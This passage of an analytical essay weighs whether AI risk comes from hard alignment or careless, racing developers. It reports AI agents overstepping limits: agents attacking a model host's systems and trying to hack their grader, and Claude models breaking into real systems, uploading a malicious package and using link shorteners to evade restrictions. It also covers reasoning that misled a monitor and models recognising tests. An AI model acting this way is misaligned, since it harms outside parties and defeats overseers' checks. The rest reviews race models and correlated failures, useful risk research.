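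The grades measure what companies do and publish, not how their models behave, and the models' behaviour hasn't matched the rankings. The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened at the two highest-rated companies. In one, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading them. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Amodei warns against treating this as one company's failure, because similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry.

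This is only weak evidence that alignment is hard. Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the most capable models, which can do more damage when they misbehave, and both companies search harder for misbehavior. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its own. A company that never searches can have a clean record even if its models misbehave.

Giving different companies' models the same test avoids this problem. In simulated office scenarios that Anthropic ran in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of cases, according to The Jerusalem Post, and other providers' models showed similar patterns. The companies had quite different safety practices, which suggests that the behaviour has a common cause in how they all train their models. But Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, so work on the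 problem reduced at least some of the behaviour once people knew about it.

Safeguards against misuse are an example of an area where developers fail mostly through carelessness. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, found that two of four leading models resisted its attacks, while the other two could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI says competitors already use the defences that these two lack.

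### Anthropic's incidents: the model or the procedure?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

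Connecting tests to live websites was a procedural choice. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes Claude's opportunity to bypass live sites' limits during those evaluations, but not its tendency to do so. The link-shortening cases are the clearest evidence of a fault in the model, because Claude went around a limit that was already in place.

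Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than a group of break-ins it disclosed over the summer and has studied more closely. Claude models had been told that their hacking exercises were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, and the models broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

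Anthropic's explanation of the incidents shifted from its procedures towards the models' behaviour as it learned more. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to failures of both operational security and alignment. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

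Investigators reached this view by restarting the models partway through the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented much of what Opus 4.7 did, but probably not what Mythos 5 did.

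In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it is hard to attribute to a misconfiguration.

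Procedure still mattered. Anthropic believes that the summer break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, and its tests indicate that the safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main ones. The harm required both a reckless model and inadequate safeguards, just as *p* requires both *m* and *u*, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame. One result suggests that the two are also not independent, because a fault in the model can weaken the check on it. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated.

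Later training made severely harmful actions less frequent. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took one about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. It would be unfair to blame earlier carelessness for the whole 50-point difference. Großmann notes that negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time, and Anthropic's testers had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The remaining 30% roughly indicates how much harmful behavior the top-rated company still can't remove. That figure may be too high, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

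These incidents are also very different from the failure MIRI fears. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Because the company's checks before release didn't detect the misalignment, the incidents are evidence that a careful developer can miss serious misalignment. They don't show how often a far more capable system would be dangerously misaligned.

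### What would settle the question

The most direct experiment would be to train several copies of one model, some with every known precaution and some without, and give them all a test that none of their trainers had seen. If the careful versions misbehaved 2% of the time and the others 40%, carelessness would explain most of the misbehavior, whereas rates of 30% and 40% would suggest that alignment is hard. Anthropic has done a small part of this experiment. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test, though it could not find the original cause of the bias.

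A comparison between companies would show whether the result holds outside one laboratory. If a low-rated developer adopted a high-rated one's methods and its models then behaved as well as the other's, that would be strong evidence that the low-rated developer had been careless. If models from every company kept misbehaving at similar rates as the companies' practices converged, that would suggest that alignment is hard.

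Both experiments assume that models behave the same way in tests as in use. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. A low rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean either that training had worked or that the model had recognised the test. It is harder for a model to mislead evaluators who read records of ordinary use, so it would help if outside evaluators searched every company's transcripts as thoroughly as Anthropic searched its own.

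It would also help if developers predicted, before each release, which kinds of misbehaviour would later be discovered. If careful developers' predictions stayed accurate as their models became more capable, Amodei's position would be much stronger. If each generation brought another serious surprise like the one with Mythos 5, residual risk would not be falling fast enough for a year or two of extra work to make it very small.

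## How much riskier does competition make each developer?

A race can raise a developer's chance of failure, *p*, in two ways. It can tempt the developer to skip precautions it knows about, and it can lead to powerful systems sooner, when researchers know fewer precautions. The loss curve determines how much *p* must rise before several developers are more dangerous than one. Under the majority rule, five developers are safer than one until competition pushes *p* from 10% to about 25%. Under the one-failure rule, five are more dangerous even if competition doesn't raise *p* at all.

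Game theorists have tried to estimate how much competition raises the risk from each developer. Their answers range from no increase to near-certain disaster, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners and whether its rivals would also slow down if it did.

### Skill against corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of *n* developers racing to build the first very powerful AI, which several later papers extend or answer. Each developer's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, *μ*. Each chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

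The maximum, *μ*, measures how much capability matters. Skipping precautions decides the race when *μ* is small, but rarely changes who wins when *μ* is large, because developers then differ so much in capability. The model also has a measure of enmity, *e*. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

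Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All developers then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because with probability *s* the AI is safe and the developer gets a success of its own instead of a rival's. The gain is *ε* × *se*/*μ*.
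- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. The loss is *ε*/*n*.

Developers stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and therefore

risk of disaster = 1 − *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, developers take every precaution and the risk is zero. With *e* and *μ* both at 1, the risk is 50% for two developers, 80% for five and 90% for ten. An extra rival makes a developer less likely to win if it takes a given precaution, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. The speed it gains by skipping the precaution stays the same.

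A lone developer in this model takes every precaution and never fails. The percentages therefore measure only the risk that carelessness adds when any developer could be perfectly safe by going slowly enough. If full precautions still left a 10% risk, developers would choose the same safety levels as before, and the risk would be 10% with one developer, 55% with two and 82% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered developers that know more. The table applies their formulas to a bitter race, where cutting corners decides who wins, and to a milder one, where skill matters much more.

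| What developers know | Bitter race (*e* = 1, *μ* = 1), two developers | Bitter race, five developers | Milder race (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 4), two developers | Milder race, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Developers take the least risk when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level depends on the gap between them. Adding developers usually narrows that gap, which leads the leader to take more risk. This is worrying today because the top three companies are within a few months of one another and benchmark scores are public.

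When developers know only their own capability, five can be slightly safer than two, as in the milder race. A strong developer expects to win without taking risks, so only weak ones cut corners. With two developers, those with a capability below 1.5 out of 4 skip some precautions. With five, competition is stiffer, and those below 3 do. The winner of a five-way race is therefore more likely to have cut corners, 24% of the time against 14%. But the strongest of five is rarely very weak, so when it does cut corners, it skips fewer precautions, and its average risk is 17% instead of 33%. Multiplying the chance that the winner cut corners by its average risk when it does gives an overall risk of 4.0% for five developers and 4.7% for two. This favors five developers over two, but not over one, because a lone developer would still take no risks.

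The finding that public knowledge is dangerous depends on the assumption that the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so that a lead improves a developer's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. In their version, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead makes winning nearly certain. Otherwise it is safer, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less.

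### What a merger would change

When no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own, enmity and the number of developers affect the risk only through their product, *en*. Halving enmity therefore lowers the risk as much as halving the number of developers. This helps with some of the objections Forethought raises to merging Western projects.

Teams inside a single project could still race each other. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 1 merge into a project that keeps all five teams. If the merger halved their enmity, the risk would fall only from 80% to 60%. If it cut their enmity to 0.2, the risk would fall to zero. Colleagues who share an employer and its profits presumably mind losing to one another much less than rival companies do, so a merger could greatly reduce racing even if the teams still competed for promotion and computing power.

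The other, more serious objection is that a merger of Western companies would leave at least one foreign rival and could worsen relations with it. In this model, four Western developers and one Chinese developer with an enmity of 0.3 produce a risk of 33%. If the four merged and the result was a hostile contest between two national projects, with an enmity of 1, the risk would rise to 50%. Going from five developers to two raises the risk if enmity grows to more than two and a half times its original level.

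Forethought can't tell whether a single American project would increase or decrease racing with China. Such a project might provoke China into trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Company executives may be no more cautious, but they can't treat their competitors as military enemies.

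Forethought also argues that competition can produce races to the top. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety only slows a developer down, but real precautions can attract customers. They can also attract recruits, as Amodei says Anthropic's do. Suppose these benefits made up for half the ground a developer loses by being careful. With *e* and *μ* at 1, the risk would fall from 50% to zero for two developers, but only from 80% to 60% for five. Five developers would take every precaution only if the benefits made up for 80% of the lost ground.

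Races to the top probably work better for some precautions than for others. Customers notice when an AI system deletes their files, and they will pay for one that doesn't. But they can't tell whether a system that behaves well now would do something terrible if it had the chance, so they give developers little reward for making that less likely. Competition may therefore make everyday products more reliable without making the failures that *p* measures much less likely.

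### Why companies race when winning is a bad bet

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what the economists call doom.

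In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies leads each one to spend a larger share of its budget on speed and a smaller share on safety, because it has more rivals to beat. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Since the industry's total resources haven't changed, the extra danger comes from how the companies spend them.

The model also has a critical market size, measured in number of companies. Above it, the expected value of building AGI turns from positive to negative for the company that builds it, but companies race anyway. In a summary by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

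As an invented example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −20 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever builds it. The builder's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If a company stays out while a rival builds AGI, its expected payoff is −0.4 × 20 = −8. Every company would prefer that nobody build AGI, but would rather build it than have a rival build it.

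The critical size matters for policies that restrict chips or other resources. Giving every company more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the danger depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few companies, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as capability. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government would need to know whether its industry was above the critical size, because the same subsidy could make a crowded race more dangerous.

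Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in the last stage of a race, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference at all. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player, *S* the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second, and *I* the cost of deployment. Then

payoff from deploying first = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

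payoff from coming second = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The term with *D* is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. With the numbers above, and with *S* and *I* at zero, raising the loss from a catastrophe from 20 to 200 lowers the payoff for deploying first from −2 to −74 and the payoff for the alternative from −8 to −80, so deploying first is still better by 6. Tan calls the cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

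The algebra is right, but it assumes that if one player waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. Suppose the rival used the extra time to raise the chance of a safe AGI from 60% to 90%. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −20, waiting would then be worth −2, the same as deploying first. If the payoff is −200, waiting would be worth −20 and deploying first −74, so a larger catastrophe would deter the player after all. A model from the research organisation RAND examines whether two states would accelerate before a race is under way. As Tan describes its result, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

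A developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals has another reason to hurry. In Tan's model, this belief adds *D* × (*π*_self − *π*_rival) to the benefit of deploying first. If a developer thinks its own AGI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, the extra benefit is 2 if *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, is 20, and 20 if *D* is 200. The developers most worried about catastrophe can therefore be the most eager to race. Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as examples. The belief can be correct, since a careful leader would lower the risk, but it can't be correct for every developer that holds it.

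Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two companies that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. An early release shows everyone whether the system is safe, and an unsafe system can be withdrawn. If a system is fairly unlikely to be unsafe, both companies may rush to release. If the chance is higher, each may wait to learn from the other's experiment, and they release less than would maximise their joint profit. If it is higher still, neither releases early. The result is encouraging for ordinary faults, but it assumes that companies survive the experiment and can undo it. Even then, they are more likely to rush if the first mover has a bigger advantage or the two systems are more similar.

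### Three racing developers against a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster developers go when they compete. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable, and devotes a fixed 5% to safety research. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also lengthens the exposure to each dangerous system along the way. In Gan's main scenario, the first effect is much stronger.

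| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule delays three developers by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, but arriving early wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the best pace for all three | 69 months | 5.8% |

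Gan traces the difference between racing and the common rule to two incentives. First, arriving early makes a developer more likely to win a commercial prize. Second, a catastrophe would ruin all three developers, but each considers only its own loss, so it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. Together, these incentives mean that a racing developer accepts another month's delay only if the delay cuts the danger by 33 times as much as the three would require if they decided together. If speed no longer affected the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If developers still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%.

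These figures rest on judgements rather than estimates. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets how strongly the prize attracts developers so that three racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan therefore assumes how fast and how dangerous the race is, and uses the model only to calculate what would happen under other arrangements. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so competition makes the industry about seven times as dangerous instead of thirteen.

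The common rule in the last row is also extreme. Developers would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. A delay of at most a year is much easier to imagine, but it leaves the risk at 47%. So the model is good evidence that racing is dangerous, but weaker evidence that governments could easily remove most of the danger.

A lone developer would choose the same pace as three developers under the best common rule, because it would be sure of the prize and would bear all of the loss. In this model, regulation could therefore slow development as much as a merger, which supports Forethought's point that governments can reduce racing without centralising. But the rule would have to bind everyone. If only one developer slowed to the coordinated pace, the others would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. One developer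 slowing down would therefore achieve about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule achieves.

Safety rules reduce the risk less if they don't limit speed. Gan considers the White House accord of September 2026, which requires controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. If such rules made every developer raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing developers would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from their customers. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4.1% if developers used the same share for safety and moved at a common pace.

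Gan finds that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace without any rule. No developer could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help it win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's AI, so each would bear the full danger of its own work. Gan notes that real publication differs from this ideal case because releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. An open-weight model published months after its developer has begun using a better one leaves much of the incentive to race in place.

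Gan assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the three racing developers are equally dangerous and fail independently, a total risk of 75% means that each has a 37% chance of failing. If a catastrophe took two failures and the developers behaved the same way, the risk would be 31%, still much higher than a lone developer's 5.8%. But in the milder scenario, each racing developer has only a 9% chance of failing, so the chance of two failures is 2.4%, which is lower than a lone developer's 3.8%.

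This comparison is biased in favor of having many developers, because Gan assumes that three developers working at a given pace are no more dangerous in total than one. Even so, racing alone doesn't determine whether one developer or many is safer. If AI is only moderately dangerous and the world can survive one failure, several racing developers can still be safer than one.

### When rivals can slow down together

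At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He thought he would. Amodei agreed that a pause would be better for the world but said an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two companies that each decide when to stop advancing for good. The danger grows as the leading company's technology improves.

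If two companies can each see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and find it best to stop too. The same holds for more than two companies, so having many rivals doesn't by itself make stopping impossible. But competing companies never stop sooner than a lone company would. If they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each may expect the other to continue, and they can end up racing until there is a disaster. The same happens if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop, whatever it did.

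Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a company also loses less by waiting to confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can destroy an agreement to stop, while much faster detection restores it.

In the second model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies can slow down and speed up again. The model assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that disaster becomes possible when the leading company's AI gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing can't last, because each company would rather slow down than face the danger. In between, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, so what each company expects of the other matters. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research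 advances faster and when companies are more patient.

This is much more hopeful than Tan's model, where a worse catastrophe never deters anyone. In these models, a company that slows down gives up some profit, but it also affects what its rival does and can lower the chance of disaster for both. In Tan's final stage, the rival deploys anyway, so slowing down gains nothing. So a company's best choice depends on whether it thinks the race has already reached that stage.

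The models also differ on the effects of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that developers are safest when they know nothing about one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers choose their safety level once and can't react to what others do, so they can use information about rivals only to judge how close the race is. Real companies release AI models every few months and watch each other's releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption. But they also keep their strongest models private for a while, and a company that had promised to slow down could cheat during that time.

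### Has competition changed safety effort?

One sign that competitive pressure erodes precautions is that the four leading companies retreated from their commitments to pause. Tan adds that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. Several researchers who left leading laboratories that year complained that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Competition could explain these cases, but a company could also make the same choices to please investors or because it had changed its mind about the danger. Without a similar company that had no rivals for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the change competition caused.

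Experiments can control for more but are less realistic. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and immediately earned it more money. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but every unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. For a player who always chose unsafe development, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

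Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% behaved no more safely than those facing 60%, and a test of players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that, among players who were level in the race and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development.

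The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns don't establish cause and effect.

Corner-cutting that spreads between developers would add to the risk of having many of them, because one reckless company could lower everyone's standards. It would also make their failures less independent. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a misaligned AI could ruin every company and everyone else. Every player also had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have behaved alone. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing the share of their computing power that goes to safety research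 each month. Outsiders could then check whether that share falls when a rival releases a stronger model.

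## Do developers fail together or separately?

Most of the calculations so far have treated developers' failures as independent. But developers read the same research, hire from one another and train their models on much of the same text, so whatever makes one fail may make the others fail too. If they would all fail in exactly the same circumstances, adding a second developer neither raises the chance of disaster nor provides an extra check.

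### A common-cause model

Suppose that with probability *ρ* (the Greek letter rho), all developers share one fate. Either they all fail, which has probability *p*, or none does. With probability 1 − *ρ*, they fail independently, as before. Each developer's own chance of failing is still *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two developers' failures. When developers share a fate, the outcome is all or nothing, so the expected harm is *p* whatever the shape of the loss curve. Therefore

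risk = *ρ* × *p* + (1 − *ρ*) × (risk if failures were independent)

With five developers, *p* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5, the chance that at least one fails is half of 10% plus half of 41%, or about 25%. The chance that all five fail is half of 10% plus half of 0.001%, or about 5%.

| Correlation (*ρ*) | At least one of five fails | At least three of five fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
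| 0.1 | 38% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, five developers are equivalent to one. As correlation rises, the protection against all of them failing disappears much sooner than the added risk that at least one fails. A correlation of only 0.1 makes it a thousand times more likely that all five fail, but barely changes the chance that at least one does.

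If *p* stays the same, correlation can't change which arrangement is safer. The formula is a weighted average of a lone developer's risk and the risk with independent failures, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the advantage or disadvantage of having five developers. But with correlation, competition can raise each developer's chance of failing by much less before five developers become riskier than one. Under the majority rule, five developers with independent failures are as risky as a lone developer with a 10% chance of failing when each of the five has about a 25% chance. That threshold drops to about 17% at a correlation of 0.5, and to about 12% at 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, five developers would therefore lose their advantage if competition doubled each one's chance of failing from 10% to 20%.

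Correlation also weakens Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument that humanity would be certain to have some advocates in a large population of AI systems. With their 10% chance of alignment and a correlation of 0.5, there would be a 45% chance that humanity had none.

Developers' failures can be correlated even if the developers have no contact, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy and each developer has a 2% chance of failing, and a 10% chance that it is hard and each has an 82% chance of failing. Suppose also that, at either level of difficulty, developers fail independently. Each developer's overall chance of failing is then 10%, and the correlation between any two developers' failures is 0.64. The chance that a majority of five fail is 9.6%, compared with 0.86% if each were known to have a 10% chance of failing. So anyone who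 is unsure whether to believe MIRI or Amodei about the difficulty of alignment should expect developers' failures to be considerably correlated.

### What developers share

Nearly all frontier models use the same basic architecture, and developers train them in the same stages, first on a huge body of text and then on feedback about their answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines the use of AI models to write and check software, lists further reasons not to treat companies' models as independent. The companies train on overlapping public data, test their models on the same benchmarks, and sometimes build on a common base model or train one model on another's outputs. A model trained on another's outputs may pick up that model's faults.

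Safety techniques may be the most important thing that developers share. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. They worry that techniques combined in a single system could fail together. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

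The three cheapest techniques were the most alike. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on ratings from an AI that follows written principles, and the third on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai think that all three could fail if

- AI became much more capable or improved in sudden jumps;
- models learned early in training to fake good behaviour;
- training on some narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, made a model misbehave generally;
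- judging an answer turned out to be little easier than producing it; or
- models behaved well in training but carried the lesson over to new situations in a dangerous way.

The two techniques that use AI feedback or a weaker AI supervisor could also fail if AI systems colluded. Five companies that all rely on these techniques would therefore share many weaknesses, even if each applied them well.

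The expensive or less developed techniques overlap less in how they fail. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which could expose a model that was faking good behaviour. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity directly, so it doesn't depend on judging answers or on AI systems refusing to collude. Only the last condition on the list could make both fail. If some developers relied on debate and others on representation engineering, their failures would be less correlated, but companies in a race have little reason to choose an expensive technique because their rivals don't use it. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning, without experiments, and call their analysis highly exploratory.

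Developers differ more in how careful they are than in what they know about aligning AI. They write different rules for their models, buy different training data, and spend different amounts on testing and security. If most failures come from carelessness, they should be less correlated than if they come from shared ignorance. In the earlier formula, *p* = *m* × *u*, the chance that training produces a misaligned system (*m*) is probably more correlated across developers than the chance that a developer then uses it (*u*). But pressure to race could make them all careless, and if models learned to recognise tests, every developer's checks could fail at once.

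### Hubinger's case for similar systems

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably all be aligned or misaligned to about the same degree. He expected training to cost far more than running a finished model, so most organisations would use copies of the first advanced system instead of building their own. A government that didn't trust a foreign system might train a rival, but it would copy the method that had already worked because a failed attempt would be so expensive. Developers would then use the first system to help build its successors, which would tend to inherit its alignment. Reckless developers would arrive later, once training was cheaper, but by then their systems would be too weak to matter.

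If he is right, whether the first advanced system is aligned largely determines whether later ones are, and the number of developers hardly matters. People would also be unlikely to see well-behaved systems fighting misaligned ones, because the two kinds would rarely exist at the same time.

One critic agreed that developers would use similar algorithms but thought that alignment would depend heavily on the data used to adapt a system to each task, which would vary. Hubinger replied that a sufficiently general system already has its aims, and that adapting it only specifies which task to do. The critic also expected most systems to be similarly aligned, but for the more optimistic reason that people would work to align them. Another commenter compared AI systems to military aircraft, because rival air forces usually fly similar designs and retire those that fall far behind. This comparison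 supports similar designs more than shared failure, because similar aircraft can have different defects.

The field in 2026 fits only part of Hubinger's prediction. Several companies train their own frontier models despite the cost, but they use much the same methods. His argument also applies to successive models from one developer. If ten successive models each had a 5% chance of misalignment, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be 40% if the failures were independent, but 23% at a correlation of 0.5.

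### Shared mistakes on tests

Nobody has enough examples of developer failures to measure directly how correlated they are, so researchers have compared the questions that different companies' models get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

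Models from the same company agreed more often, but in the second collection accuracy mattered much more. Agreement between two models was about 2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, and more than 13 points higher if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

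*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that better models make more similar mistakes. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. They then subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If the trend continues, having many developers will offer less protection as AI becomes more dangerous.

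Correlated errors limit what a group of models can achieve by voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by twelve models for 224 problems and found that voting brought less than half the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently. Mixing different models helped more than changing the programming language or the instructions. But the 15 models in the Colombian law test rarely all failed together, since at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. Such a group does much better when one success is enough than when success takes a majority.

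Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured whether models fail on the same questions, which is closer to *ρ* than whether they give the same wrong answer. Among 15 models from nine companies, the correlation of errors between models from different companies was 0.46 on a mixed set of tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Between models from the same company, it was 0.53 and 0.40. Choosing a second model from a different company therefore made errors only slightly more independent.

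Correlations between pairs can also understate how often everybody fails. Suppose three developers each have a 50% chance of failing, with no correlation between any two of them. The chance that all three fail is 12.5% if they are fully independent, but it can be anywhere from zero to 25% with the same pairwise figures. When Chen tested 67 models from 21 companies on 330 maths problems, all the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a calculation from the pairwise figures predicted 2.3%. A common cause would produce such an excess, but the number of problems is small, and errors in the answer key would produce the same result.

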